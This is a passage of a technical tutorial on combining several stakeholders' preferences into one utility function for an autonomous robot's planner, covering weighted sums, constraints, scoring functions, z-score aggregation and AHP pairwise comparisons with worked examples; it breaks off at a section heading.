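# Turning several stakeholders' preferences into one utility function for an autonomous agent

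## The task, the people and the example used throughout

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions in carrying out a task, such as a robot that vacuums an office or software that moves work between the servers of a data centre. It relies on a planner, a program that searches through possible plans and returns the best one it finds. The best plan is usually the one that scores highest on a utility function, a formula that turns everything of interest about a plan into a single number. Stakeholders are the people affected by the agent's plans, such as those who own the robot, work beside it or answer for its safety. They often want different things from the same machine, and somebody has to turn their preferences into the one formula that the planner needs.

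### Why one number

Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a short corridor full of people or by a long detour that is nearly empty. The detour means fewer collisions, while the corridor saves time and battery, so the planner can't choose between them just by measuring the collisions, minutes and watt-hours for each. It also needs an exchange rate, such as how many extra minutes one avoided collision is worth.

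A weighted sum supplies the rate. For each objective (something the agent should do well on, which software engineers call a "quality attribute") the designer picks a measure, such as the expected number of collisions per mission, and a scoring function that turns the measure into a score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The planner multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the products:

$$U(p) = w_{safety}\, s_{safety}(p) + w_{speed}\, s_{speed}(p) + w_{energy}\, s_{energy}(p)$$

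Here $p$ is a plan, each $s$ is a score, and the weights sum to 1. Wohlrab and Garlan (2021), in *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe a robot example where one person's answers give weights of about 0.8 for safety and 0.1 each for speed and energy. The table below applies those weights to invented scores for the two routes, then moves the 0.8 from safety to speed.

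| Route | Safety score | Speed score | Energy score | Utility, safety weighted 0.8 | Utility, speed weighted 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Detour | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.46 |

With the first set of weights the robot takes the detour, and with the second it takes the corridor, although the building and the robot are the same. The weights determine how much one score must rise to make up for a loss in another. When safety has a weight of 0.8 and speed a weight of 0.1, losing 0.1 of the safety score lowers utility by 0.08, and the speed score must rise by 0.8 to offset that.

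A plan's outcome is uncertain because, for example, a person might step out of a doorway. The planner therefore compares plans by their expected utility, which is the average utility of a plan's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is.

### What can be traded and what cannot

In a weighted sum, good performance on one objective makes up for bad performance on another. Often that is just what people want. It is absurd when the bad performance consists of a robot stranded in a corridor with a flat battery, however quickly and gently it got there. For such cases designers use a constraint, a limit that a plan must meet and that no score elsewhere can buy off. The planner's problem then becomes

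$$\max_{p \in F} U(p)$$

where $F$ is the set of plans that meet every constraint. The constraints decide which plans are in the running, and the utility function ranks the ones that remain.

*Run-Time Adaptation of Quality Attributes for Automated Planning* (Wohlrab, Meira-Góes and Vierhauser, 2022) shows the difference between a penalty and a constraint, using a robot that moves goods between six locations. The robot's objectives are safety, privacy and travel time. A route's privacy penalty is 1 for each semi-private location and 2 for each private one, so the robot will still cross a private location if that saves enough time or risk. With equal weights, the best route runs through locations 4 and 5. Then an important person enters the area and location 5 becomes off limits. A higher penalty would only discourage the visit, so the designers add a constraint that rules out every plan passing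 through location 5, regardless of its utility.

The same quantity can be both a constraint and an objective. Safety is a constraint when the number of collisions per mission is limited, and an objective because fewer collisions are still better below that limit. If two constraints contradict each other, $F$ is empty and the planner has no plan to return. Weights can't cause this problem, because some available plan scores highest whatever weights people choose.

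### Where the problem came from

Utility functions came to this field from economics. In 1968 Sutherland proposed a market in which users would bid for computer time according to their own utility functions. Utility functions became common in self-managing software only in the early 2000s, when researchers at IBM and elsewhere were working on "autonomic computing", or computer systems that run themselves under high-level human guidance.

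*Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems* (Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues, 2004) compares rules, goals and utility functions as ways to guide a system. An administrator who writes rules for what to do in each situation has to know the system's low-level workings. Setting goals, such as a maximum response time, doesn't require that knowledge, but a goal is either met or not, so it doesn't guide the system to improve further once it is met. A utility function scores how desirable each state is, so the system can look for the best state it can reach.

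They tried this on three servers shared by a simulated trading website and a long-running batch job. The website's utility was close to 1,000 at fast response times and fell steeply towards zero at around 30 milliseconds. The batch job's utility rose with its number of servers, but on a much lower scale. As web traffic grew, the software shifted servers to the website. When traffic was so heavy that even three servers would give the website no utility, the software gave all three to the batch job. This was correct under the formula, but it would have dismayed an operator who preferred a slow website to an abandoned one. The fault would have been in the utility curve someone had drawn.

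Walsh and colleagues concluded by warning that people will often find it hard to express their utility for the parts of a large system, and they called for better ways of asking. The year before, in *Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation*, Boutilier, Das and colleagues had studied how to obtain utilities a little at a time, but they put the questions to the programs that managed each application, and how to ask people remained an open problem.

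For some years designers mostly defined utility functions by hand. Wohlrab and Garlan complain that most work using these functions leaves readers to define them manually, with little guidance. One example they cite is *User Guidance of Resource-Adaptive Systems* (Sousa, Balan and colleagues, 2008), in which every weight starts at 1 and the user of a mobile device changes the weights with sliders. The complaint is a little harsh here, since the system also came with ready-made templates such as "fast" and "accurate". But it served one user at a time, so no one had to decide whose weights to use. In larger systems with competing objectives, designers generally fix the weights in advance with help from domain experts. *Juggling Preferences in a World of Uncertainty* warns that these weights may no longer suit the conditions the system meets at runtime.

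In 2010, Sawyer, Bencomo and colleagues criticised the weighted sum itself in *Requirements-Aware Systems*, a research agenda for self-adaptive systems, meaning software that changes its own behaviour as its surroundings change. They called the sum the usual technique, but objected that correct weights are very hard to identify and that a single total hides conflicts between goals when it should expose them. Their example was a home heating system that has to balance comfort, cost and the differing needs of the people in the house. They wanted those people to be involved in the decisions interactively while the system runs.

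Wohlrab and Garlan took up the agenda, first in a short 2021 paper that covered only priorities and left hard constraints for later. Wohlrab and Garlan (2022), in *A negotiation support system for defining utility functions for multi-stakeholder self-adaptive systems*, added constraints, a check for conflicts among them, and a web tool. They kept the weighted sum because they considered it lightweight and it was already common in working systems. This only partly answers the second objection, because their procedure identifies conflicts before the formula is written, but the finished formula still combines everything into one total.

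### The robot and its three stakeholders

Wohlrab and Garlan use the example of a robot, such as a vacuum cleaner, with three objectives: safety, speed and energy. They measure safety by the expected number of collisions, speed in metres per second and energy by battery charge. Of the three stakeholders, the safety expert puts safety first, the energy expert puts energy first and the end user puts speed first. Wohlrab and Garlan wrote these roles so that the priorities would clash, then had volunteers play the end user in a study of the tool.

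Each stakeholder also has an authority level, a number that sets how much weight their input gets on a given objective. The energy expert has a high level for energy, the safety expert for safety and the end user for speed; each has a default level for the other objectives. Together they enter five constraints and give a reason for each.

| No. | Stakeholder | Constraint | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
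| 1 | Energy expert | Battery charge at least 5 mAh | The robot must never run out of energy |
| 2 | Safety expert | Speed at most 1 m/s | Experiments showed the robot to be unsafe at higher speeds |
| 3 | Safety expert | At most 2.5 expected collisions | A rule labelled SAFETYLEG363 |
| 4 | End user | Speed at least 2 m/s | The robot must meet its deadlines |
| 5 | End user | Battery charge at least 1 | Running out of power would be undesirable |

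The figures are placeholders. A robot vacuum's battery usually holds a few thousand mAh, so a reserve of 5 mAh is tiny. The example is meant to show how the limits relate to each other. Constraints 1 and 5 are compatible, because any plan that keeps the charge at 5 also keeps it above 1. Constraints 2 and 4 cannot both hold, so the planner cannot produce a plan while both apply.

The safety expert's speed limit is meant to prevent accidents, but the end user has higher authority over speed. If the group settles the clash by authority, the end user can overrule the limit to meet a deadline, even though the safety expert has the crash data.

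### The procedure in outline

The full route from three people's opinions to a working planner has seven steps.

1. **Compare.** Working alone, each stakeholder states for every pair of objectives which one they prefer and how strongly, and the tool derives weights from the answers by the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a method of Thomas Saaty's.
2. **Check consistency.** The tool looks for answers by one person that contradict each other, such as safety over speed, speed over energy and energy over safety, and asks for a revision where it finds them.
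3. **Enter constraints.** Each stakeholder sets upper or lower limits and gives a reason for each.
4. **Check agreement.** The tool compares the stakeholders' rankings of the objectives and picks out limits that cannot hold together.
5. **Negotiate.** The stakeholders read each other's reasons, discuss them, and revise their preferences or limits.
6. **Combine.** The tool averages the weights that still differ, and can give some stakeholders more influence than others.
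7. **Plan.** The planner searches for the plan with the highest utility among those that meet the constraints.

Wohlrab and Garlan label their own steps A to E. They treat combining preferences as part of negotiation and leave planning to separate software. They also expect a group to repeat the steps, since people change their minds and the robot's surroundings change.

### Values, beliefs and misunderstandings

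The sensible response to two stakeholders giving different answers depends on why the answers differ. Wohlrab and Garlan do not sort disagreements by cause, but their example and their volunteers' remarks provide material for doing so.

Some disagreements are about values. The safety expert and the end user could agree on how many collisions to expect at each speed and still want different speeds, because one minds collisions more and the other minds lateness more. One volunteer playing the end user asked for the safety expert's reasons, heard them, and still kept the 2 m/s limit, accepting "a little [safety] risk" to meet the deadlines. Experiments can't settle a difference like that, so the group has to bargain, defer to someone's authority or average their preferences.

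The two speed limits rest largely on beliefs about facts. The safety expert believes the robot is unsafe above 1 m/s, and the end user believes it will miss its deadlines below 2 m/s. Either could be wrong. Perhaps the experiments took place in an unusually crowded room, or a shorter route would let the robot meet its deadlines at walking pace. Someone can check these beliefs, and one volunteer wanted to start by asking what had led each side to its number. Averaging the limits is a poor remedy because, if both beliefs are true, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s would be both unsafe and late. In that case, the group would have to give up one of the two aims or change the robot. That choice is still a question of values, but the group would be better informed when making it.

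Other disagreements are misunderstandings in which people use one word for different quantities. Even Wohlrab and Garlan use "energy" both for the watt-hours a mission consumes, where less is better, and for the charge left in the battery, where more is better. They also use "speed" for both the duration of a mission and metres per second. Two people who rank "energy" differently may only mean different measures. Defining each measure before anyone ranks anything addresses this, and Wohlrab and Garlan spent the first five to ten minutes of each session clarifying the context and answering questions.

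You can't tell from the weights alone why stakeholders disagree. A stakeholder might put a weight of 0.8 on safety because they dread collisions, because they think collisions are far more frequent than they are, or because they assume "safety" also covers battery fires. The tool asks for a written reason with each constraint, but stakeholders set preferences with a slider, so somebody usually has to ask them why they chose their weights.

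## Choosing objectives, measures and scoring functions

Before comparing objectives such as safety and speed, the group needs to agree on which ones belong in the utility function and how to measure each one. Someone then has to define scoring functions that turn the measurements into scores. Wohlrab and Garlan assume that stakeholders already know the relevant objectives and how to measure them, and leave methods for finding the scoring functions to future work.

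### Objectives that mean one thing

Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, developed objectives for ranking ways to supply Ruhr University Bochum, in Germany, with carbon-free energy in 2045. They interviewed 16 people, including building managers, student representatives and energy experts, about what mattered to them, using a master list from earlier studies as a prompt. They sorted the answers into five broad objectives and eleven narrower ones, then gave each narrower objective a measure and a preferred direction. For example, they measured investment cost in millions of euros a year, with lower being better. Regulatory burden has no natural unit, so experts rated it from 1 to 7.

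People can interpret the same measure differently. One objective was energy diversity, measured by an index of the mix of energy sources. One stakeholder gave it no weight because more kinds of technology would need more staff. Another gave it little weight because a variety of suppliers mattered too. The first answer also shows how double counting can happen, since staffing was already a separate objective. Someone who marks diversity down for the staff it needs and also puts weight on staffing counts staffing twice.

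A simple check is to ask why each objective matters. If the only answer is another objective on the list, one of the two should go. The robot's end user wants speed measured in metres per second because of deadlines, but mission duration measures punctuality directly. A faster robot can still arrive later, because one that takes a 600-metre detour at 1 m/s arrives after ten minutes, while one that covers 300 metres at 0.8 m/s arrives after little more than six. Including both speed and duration in the formula would give punctuality two weights. Duration and energy use also tend to rise together, but both can stay if people care about them for separate reasons, such as late deliveries and a battery too low for the next job.

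Watt-hours consumed is a better measure of energy for comparing plans than the charge left at the end, which also depends on how full the battery was at the start. The charge left is still the right quantity for a constraint against running flat. From here on, safety means expected collisions per mission, speed means mission duration and energy means watt-hours consumed, and lower values are better for all three.

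### Why raw measures cannot be added

Here are invented measurements for the corridor and the detour.

| Route | Expected collisions | Duration (minutes) | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 1.25 | 12 | 8 |
| Detour | 0.25 | 22 | 14 |

In their 2021 paper, Wohlrab and Garlan write the utility of a mission $m$ as

$$U(m) = 0.8\,\text{safety}(m) + 0.1\,\text{duration}(m) + 0.1\,\text{energy}(m)$$

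and define safety as the expected number of collisions, duration as the number of time steps and energy as the watt-hours consumed. The planner is supposed to maximise $U$. Taken literally, every extra collision raises utility by 0.8, and the ideal robot hits as many people as it can while taking its time and draining its battery. This is almost certainly shorthand, since they go on to discuss functions that turn a quantity into a preference, and their later journal article puts a scoring function in each of the three places. But a programmer who copied the line into a planner would get the wrong robot.

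Reversing the sign so that the planner minimises the total doesn't fix the problem. With duration in minutes, the total is 3.0 for the corridor and 3.8 for the detour, so the robot takes the corridor. With duration in hours, the total is 1.82 for the corridor and 1.64 for the detour, so it takes the detour, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

*Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making* (Wolfert, 2026) gives a similar example with two job offers. Job A rates 15 for growth and pays 50,000 euros; job B rates 20 and pays 45,000. With weights of 0.6 on growth and 0.4 on salary, A wins easily. If the analyst writes the salaries in thousands of euros, B wins by 30 to 29.

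### Scoring functions

The simplest scoring function is a straight line between a worst and a best level:

$$s(x) = \frac{x_{worst} - x}{x_{worst} - x_{best}}$$

Levels worse than the worst level score 0, and levels better than the best score 1. Suppose the best level is no collisions and the worst is 2.5, the safety expert's limit. The corridor's 1.25 collisions then score $(2.5 - 1.25)/2.5 = 0.5$. With ranges of 10 to 30 minutes for duration and 4 to 24 Wh for energy, the same formula gives all six scores of the two routes in the opening example.

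A straight line treats every minute alike, which is a poor description of a deadline. Wohlrab and Garlan suggest a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that stays near 1 while a level is "good enough", falls steeply, and flattens near 0 once the level is "insufficient". If $g$ is the good-enough level and $b$ the insufficient one, a convenient version is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(x - m)}}, \qquad m = \frac{g + b}{2}, \qquad k = \frac{2\ln 19}{b - g}$$

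which gives a score of 0.95 at $g$ and 0.05 at $b$. Say 15 minutes is good enough and 25 is insufficient. Then $m$ is 20, $k$ is about 0.59, and the 22-minute detour scores 0.24, where the straight line gave it 0.4. The 12-minute corridor rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

The shape of a scoring function can decide the route. For someone who weights safety at 0.55 and splits the remaining weight evenly, the detour beats the corridor by 0.70 to 0.66 when duration is scored with the straight line, but the corridor wins by 0.68 to 0.66 with the sigmoid. So a group that negotiates its weights but lets a programmer pick the curves has left part of the decision to the programmer.

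Bergup and colleagues used bisection to find the shape of stakeholders' scoring functions, asking each person to name the level halfway in value between worst and best. If someone says that cutting a mission from 30 minutes to 25 is worth as much as cutting it from 25 to 10, then 25 minutes scores 0.5. To save time, the interviewers did this only for each person's most important measures and assumed straight lines for the others. Most of the elicited curves were steepest at the bad end, meaning that people cared more about improving a poor result than improving a good one.

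When outcomes are uncertain and the scoring function is curved, the planner should score each possible outcome and then average the scores. Suppose a route takes 12 minutes on three missions out of four and 28 minutes on the fourth. The average time, 16 minutes, scores 0.91 on the sigmoid above, but the expected utility is the average of the four scores, which is only 0.75. An expected number of collisions is already an average, so scoring it gives the correct expected utility only where the function is a straight line.

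### Setting the ends of the scale

Someone still has to choose the worst and best values for each objective, and one way is to fix them in advance. Timp, Yorke-Smith and Wolfert (2026), in *Solving Highly Constrained Multi-Objective Decision Problems with Preference-Guided Metaheuristics*, use the straight-line formula on a scale of 0 to 100 and derive the endpoints from the problem. For delivery routes, the upper endpoint for total distance is the distance the fleet would drive if every customer had a separate vehicle. For ship scheduling, they ran a solver to find the lowest and highest achievable values of each objective.

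When the ends of the range are fixed, a plan's score depends only on that plan. However, the range affects what a weight means, so people need to know the range before they give their weights, as a later section explains.

Another way is to compare each plan with the best one found on each objective. Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson's *What Impact do my Preferences Have?* plans paths for a robot on a small map and divides each of a path's costs by the lowest cost that any path achieves on that objective.

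| Path | Travel time | Collision cost | Privacy cost | Ratios to the lowest | Total with weights 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through locations 3 and 4 | 3.414 | 2 | 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1.5 |
| Through location 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1.172, 1, 2 | 1.293 |

Lower is better here, so the robot goes through location 2. The method has the advantage of needing no agreed range, but it fails when the lowest cost is zero, because the ratio's denominator is then zero. This could easily happen under the paper's own rules, where unobstructed edges have no collision cost and public locations have no privacy cost.

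Values near zero are almost as bad. If the safest path has 0.01 expected collisions and another has 0.05, the second gets a collision ratio of 5. With equal weights, this penalizes it more than being four times as long as the shortest path would. Finding an even safer path also raises the collision ratios of all the others, much as raising the weight on safety would.

A third way is to take each option's score, subtract the average score of the options currently being considered, and divide by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. The result, called a z-score, is positive for options that do better than average. Wolfert recommends this method as part of a much broader criticism of weighted sums.

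### Does a sum of scores express a preference?

*Monetisation and Cost Function Scalarisation Cannot Guarantee Valid Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (Wolfert, November 2026) argues that adding up weighted scores is not a valid way to combine preferences. Scalarisation means reducing several objectives to one number. Two scores that both run from 0 to 1 don't necessarily share a unit, so 0.1 of a safety score may not be worth as much as 0.1 of an energy score.

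The exchange rate between objectives depends on both their weights and the scales used to score them. If an analyst multiplies an objective's scores by $a$, its weight $w$ must become $w/a$ to preserve the trade-off. If the scoring range changes but the weights don't, the formula may select a different plan even though no stakeholder's preferences have changed.

Wolfert also objects that a single scoring function hides conflicts between stakeholders who want opposite things from the same measure, such as project duration. An operations manager may prefer a longer project because it leaves some slack, while a commercial manager wants it finished sooner so that revenue starts.

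The proposed alternative starts with a separate preference function for each person and each measure, on a scale from 0 to 100. The analyst drops plans that are infeasible or that any person finds unacceptable, converts the remaining scores to z-scores, and adds them:

$$Z(x) = \sum_k \sum_i W_k\, w_{k,i}\, \frac{p_{k,i}(x) - \mu_{k,i}}{\sigma_{k,i}}$$

Here $p_{k,i}(x)$ is person $k$'s score for plan $x$ on objective $i$, $W_k$ is that person's importance, and $w_{k,i}$ is the weight they give the objective. The mean $\mu_{k,i}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{k,i}$ come from that person's scores across the options.

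Units no longer matter in this formula, so job B wins whether the salaries are in euros or in thousands of euros. They don't matter with a fixed range either, as long as the analyst converts the ends of the range too. The salary example is therefore a good argument against adding raw numbers, but not against adding scores.

Wolfert claims that the z-score method gives a unique ranking. One way to test this is to remove an option and see whether the others keep their order. The table below shows the result for Wolfert's first example, which weights functionality at 0.4, footprint at 0.1 and costs at 0.5. All scores are preferences, so higher is better. The last column is a new calculation using the same formula.

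| Option | Functionality | Footprint | Costs | Total with all four | Total without A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 0.69 | – |
| A2 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| A3 | 20 | 45 | 55 | −0.39 | −0.23 |
| A4 | 85 | 60 | 0 | −0.44 | −0.12 |

The ranking is unique for a given list of options, but it can change when the list does. With all four options present, A3 beats A4. Without A1, A4 beats A3, although neither has changed. A plain weighted sum of the same scores ties A3 and A4 at 40 points each, with or without A1.

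Subtracting the mean takes the same amount from every option, so it can't affect the order. Dividing by $\sigma$ has the same effect as dividing each weight by the corresponding $\sigma$. The alternative is therefore still a weighted sum, but its exchange rate depends partly on how much the available options vary. By Wolfert's own rule about rescaled scores, the trade-off changes whenever adding or removing an option alters the spread.

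The effect is extreme with only two options, because on each objective the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1. For someone who weights safety at 0.8 and time at 0.2, the detour totals 0.6 and the corridor −0.6. The totals would be the same if the detour avoided a hundredth of a collision instead of a whole one, and the robot would still take the detour, which is ten minutes longer.

Wolfert regards preference as relative to the available options, so may not see this as a fault. That position is arguable when a committee is choosing among four building designs. It is much harder to accept for a planner that generates and discards thousands of candidates, because the rate at which it trades safety for speed would then depend on which bad plans the search had evaluated.

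Timp and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they built the method into a search algorithm. The mean and standard deviation changed with each new generation of candidates, so scores from different generations were not comparable. They put the best solution found so far back into every new pool before scoring. This makes it comparable with the new candidates, but the exchange rate still changes. A designer could instead calculate the mean and standard deviation once, from a reference set of plans, and keep them. This would work, but it would mean using a fixed scale again.

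In a companion paper, *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, Özer and Wolfert (2026) criticize the practice of discarding every option that another option beats on the raw measures before asking what people prefer. They constructed six small problems, some with target values, such as a room temperature that is neither hot nor cold. In three of the six, this filter discarded the option that the preferences would have ranked first, whichever combination of "more is better" and "less is better" they tried.

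It makes sense to score plans before filtering them, because a scoring function can peak at a target. If all weights are positive, the plan with the highest weighted sum also has no rival that does at least as well on every score and better on one.

The critique does not rule out a weighted sum with fixed ranges, but it identifies two real risks. People may give weights without knowing the ranges, and a shared scoring function may hide a disagreement. Where the safety expert and the end user truly want different things from one measure, each needs a separate scoring function.

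### What adding takes for granted

Özer and Wolfert note that their own total is also a sum with a separate term for each measure, so it rests on the same two assumptions as any other such sum. The first is compensation, described earlier, in which a good score on one objective can make up for a bad one on another. The second is preferential independence, which means that people's preferences on one objective don't depend on the levels of the others. In the robot's formula, for instance, a better safety score adds the same utility whether the mission is fast or slow.

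A robot that never leaves its dock violates both assumptions. It hits nobody and uses no energy, so it scores 1 for safety, 1 for energy and 0 for speed. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, its utility is 0.9, which is higher than the detour's 0.81. But nobody values a safe, energy-efficient robot that doesn't do its job.

A 30-minute limit on the mission would exclude this plan, but it would still allow one in which the robot moves very slowly and finishes after 29 minutes. That plan scores 1, 0.05 and 0.9, and it also ranks above the detour.

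The usual alternative is to multiply the scores, with the weights as exponents:

$$U(p) = s_{safety}^{\,w_{safety}} \cdot s_{speed}^{\,w_{speed}} \cdot s_{energy}^{\,w_{energy}}$$

A score of zero on any objective with a positive weight now makes the whole utility zero, and a score near zero is expensive to offset. Bergup and colleagues use a formula that covers the sum, the product and everything in between:

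$$U(p) = \left(\sum_i w_i\, s_i(p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this is the weighted sum. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, it becomes the weighted product. Lower values of $\gamma$ allow less compensation. The next table applies it to the four plans.

| Plan | Scores (safety, speed, energy) | Sum ($\gamma = 1$) | $\gamma = 0.2$ | Product ($\gamma = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.5, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.570 | 0.558 | 0.556 |
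| Detour | 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.810 | 0.789 | 0.783 |
| Creep | 1, 0.05, 0.9 | 0.895 | 0.785 | 0.733 |
| Stay in dock | 1, 0, 1 | 0.900 | 0.590 | 0 |

The detour ranks first narrowly at 0.2 and clearly under the product. Leaving the robot in its dock still outranks the corridor at 0.2, so even this low setting cannot replace a constraint.

The product also has a weakness, because its ranking depends on where zero is set. Adding 0.1 to every plan's speed score would leave the order under the sum unchanged, but under the product the creeping robot would move ahead of the detour, 0.82 to 0.80. Anyone who multiplies scores therefore has to choose a worst level that really makes a plan worthless.

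When all scores are above zero, ranking plans by the product is the same as ranking them by a weighted sum of the logarithms of their scores. For a positive $\gamma$, a weighted sum of $s^{\gamma}$ gives the same ranking as the formula above. If outcomes are certain, a designer whose planner accepts only sums can therefore build the logarithm or power into the scoring functions and still use a weighted sum.

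Neither form can represent an objective whose preferred direction depends on another objective. For example, an end user may want the robot to hurry when the way is clear but go slowly when it is likely to bump into someone, because faster collisions hurt more. Both forms always reward a faster mission. A better measure, such as expected injury, solves the problem here because it accounts for both the number of collisions and the speed of each.

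Bergup and colleagues tested whether real stakeholders accept the additive model. Twelve of their interviewees returned for a second round and gave eleven sets of preferences, since two answered jointly. The interviewers described hypothetical energy systems that did well on different objectives and asked whether people found them equally good overall. The stakeholders largely rejected what the additive model implied, and wanted good performance on one objective to compensate much less for poor performance on another. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 0.2 as their baseline for ranking 691 possible energy systems.

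This is a small group deciding about one campus, and the researchers describe their estimate of $\gamma$ as rough. A low $\gamma$ has the same effect on a ranking as more sharply curved scoring functions, so some of the resistance to compensation could come from curvature in the measures for which the researchers had assumed a straight line. Either way, a plain sum of straight-line scores, which is the form a programmer is most likely to choose, would have misrepresented these people's preferences.

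The robot's stakeholders could answer a similar question in a few minutes by comparing two equally safe plans, one scoring 0.5 on both speed and energy, the other scoring 1 on speed and 0 on energy. If speed and energy have equal weights, the weighted sum rates the plans the same. If a stakeholder clearly prefers the balanced plan, their utility function needs a lower $\gamma$ or more sharply curved scores.

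## Turning one person's pairwise comparisons into weights

Once the objectives and scoring functions are settled, each stakeholder has to supply weights. Few people can say offhand that safety deserves 0.8 of the total, but most can say whether they prefer safety to speed, and roughly how strongly. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) derives weights from such comparisons. *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures* (Saaty, 1977) introduced its 1-to-9 scale and the eigenvalue calculation that converts the comparisons into weights.

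### The questions and the matrix

The stakeholder sees two objectives at a time and picks a phrase, which the tool converts into a number.

| Answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Equally preferred | 1 |
| Moderately preferred | 3 |
| Strongly preferred | 5 |
| Very strongly preferred | 7 |
| Extremely preferred | 9 |
| In between | 2, 4, 6, 8 |

The number stands for a ratio of weights. Someone who very strongly prefers safety to speed is taken to mean that safety's weight should be about 7 times speed's. (Whether people can sensibly answer such a question before anyone has told them the ranges is a problem for the next section.)

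The tool puts the answers in a comparison matrix, where the entry $a_{ij}$ measures how strongly the person prefers objective $i$ to objective $j$. The mirror entry is the reciprocal, $a_{ji} = 1/a_{ij}$, and the diagonal is all ones, so the person answers only one question per pair. For $n$ objectives, that is $n(n-1)/2$ questions: 3 for the robot's three objectives, 10 for five and 45 for ten.

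### Two ways to compute the weights

In Wohlrab and Garlan's example, a stakeholder very strongly prefers safety to speed (7), extremely prefers safety to energy (9), and is indifferent between speed and energy (1). The simplest way to get weights from these answers is to take the geometric mean of each row (the $n$th root of the product of its $n$ entries) and divide each mean by their total so that the weights sum to 1.

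| | Safety | Speed | Energy | Row product | Cube root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 7 | 9 | 63 | 3.979 | 0.799 |
| Speed | 1/7 | 1 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.523 | 0.105 |
| Energy | 1/9 | 1 | 1 | 0.111 | 0.481 | 0.096 |

These round to the 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 used earlier. Even unrounded, they don't reproduce the person's answers exactly. Safety's weight is 7.6 times speed's, where the person said 7, and 8.3 times energy's, where the person said 9. No set of weights could do better on all three answers at once, because 7 and 9 together imply a slight preference for speed over energy, and the person said there was none.

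Saaty's own method, which Wohlrab and Garlan use, is the principal eigenvector. Start with equal weights. Give each objective a new weight by multiplying each entry in its row by the current weight of the objective in that column and adding up the products. Rescale the results to sum to 1 and repeat. After one round the weights are 0.800, 0.101 and 0.099, and after a few more they settle at 0.799, 0.105 and 0.096, the same as before. At that point another round multiplies every weight by the same factor, the principal eigenvalue $\lambda_{max}$:

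$$A w = \lambda_{max} w$$

Here $\lambda_{max}$ is 3.007. If the answers were perfectly consistent, every $a_{ij}$ would equal $w_i/w_j$, so each of the $n$ products $a_{ij}w_j$ in row $i$ would equal $w_i$, and $\lambda_{max}$ would be exactly $n$. Saaty also proved the converse, that the answers are perfectly consistent if $\lambda_{max}$ equals $n$. Any inconsistency makes $\lambda_{max}$ greater than $n$.

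### Measuring contradiction

Saaty's consistency index is the excess of the eigenvalue over $n$, divided by $n - 1$:

$$CI = \frac{\lambda_{max} - n}{n - 1}$$

$CI$ is hard to interpret on its own, so Saaty divided it by the random index, $RI$, which is the average $CI$ of matrices filled at random from the same scale. The result is the consistency ratio, $CR = CI/RI$. A ratio of 1 means the answers contradict each other about as much as random ones do, and the usual limit is 0.10. Wohlrab and Garlan use a random index of 0.58 for three objectives. For larger matrices, Csató and Petróczy's *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method* (2020) uses 0.884 for four, 1.109 for five and 1.486 for ten.

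With three objectives there is a shortcut. Let $q$ be the preference implied by going through the middle objective, divided by the one the person stated directly:

$$q = \frac{a_{12}\,a_{23}}{a_{13}}, \qquad \lambda_{max} = 1 + q^{1/3} + q^{-1/3}$$

In the published matrix, $q = 7 \times 1/9 = 0.78$, so the index is 0.0035. The ratio is about 0.006 (Wohlrab and Garlan round it to 0.01), so this person easily passes the consistency check.

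Suppose someone strongly prefers safety to speed (5), moderately prefers speed to energy (3), and strongly prefers energy to safety (5). These preferences are circular, but both methods still return weights: 0.33 for safety, 0.28 for speed and 0.39 for energy. The weights look like those of a moderate person who slightly favours saving energy. If the planner used them, the corridor would beat the detour by 0.73 to 0.60, and nothing in the formula would reveal the inconsistency.

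The consistency ratio does show it. $q$ is $5 \times 3$ divided by $1/5$, or 75, so the eigenvalue is 5.45 and the ratio is about 2.1, which means the answers are about twice as inconsistent as random ones. The weights put energy above speed, which contradicts one of the three answers, but any ranking would contradict at least one.

To show the person what to fix, the tool checks the objectives three at a time and flags the triples in which $a_{jk}$ is far from $a_{ik}/a_{ij}$. In this case, the person rated safety 5 times as important as speed but only a fifth as important as energy. Speed should therefore be 1/25 as important as energy, but the person entered 3. Wohlrab and Garlan's web tool lists the three preferences in a row with an explanation that the first two imply the opposite of the third, though it can't determine which of the three is the mistake.

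With more objectives, it can often make a good guess. Suppose a person adds privacy as a fourth objective and gives these answers: safety over speed 5, safety over energy 7, safety over privacy 3, speed over energy 2, privacy over speed 3, energy over privacy 5. The ratio is 0.50.

| Triple | Implied divided by stated preference |
|---|---|
| Safety, speed, energy | 1.4 |
| Safety, speed, privacy | 0.56 |
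| Safety, energy, privacy | 11.7 |
| Speed, energy, privacy | 30 |

Both bad triples include the comparison between energy and privacy. If the person moved that slider the wrong way and meant to rate privacy over energy at 5, correcting it lowers the ratio to 0.03.

Passing the test isn't evidence that the answers are right. Someone who leaves every slider in the middle gets a perfect ratio of 0 and three equal weights. The ratio also depends on how strong the preferences are, not only on whether they fit together. If a slider allowed values between 1 and 2, a person could prefer safety to speed by 1.2, speed to energy by 1.2 and energy to safety by 1.2, and pass with a ratio of 0.03, although these preferences are just as circular as before. A tool should therefore check for circles separately, which is easy because it only needs the direction of each preference.

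### An orderly person who fails

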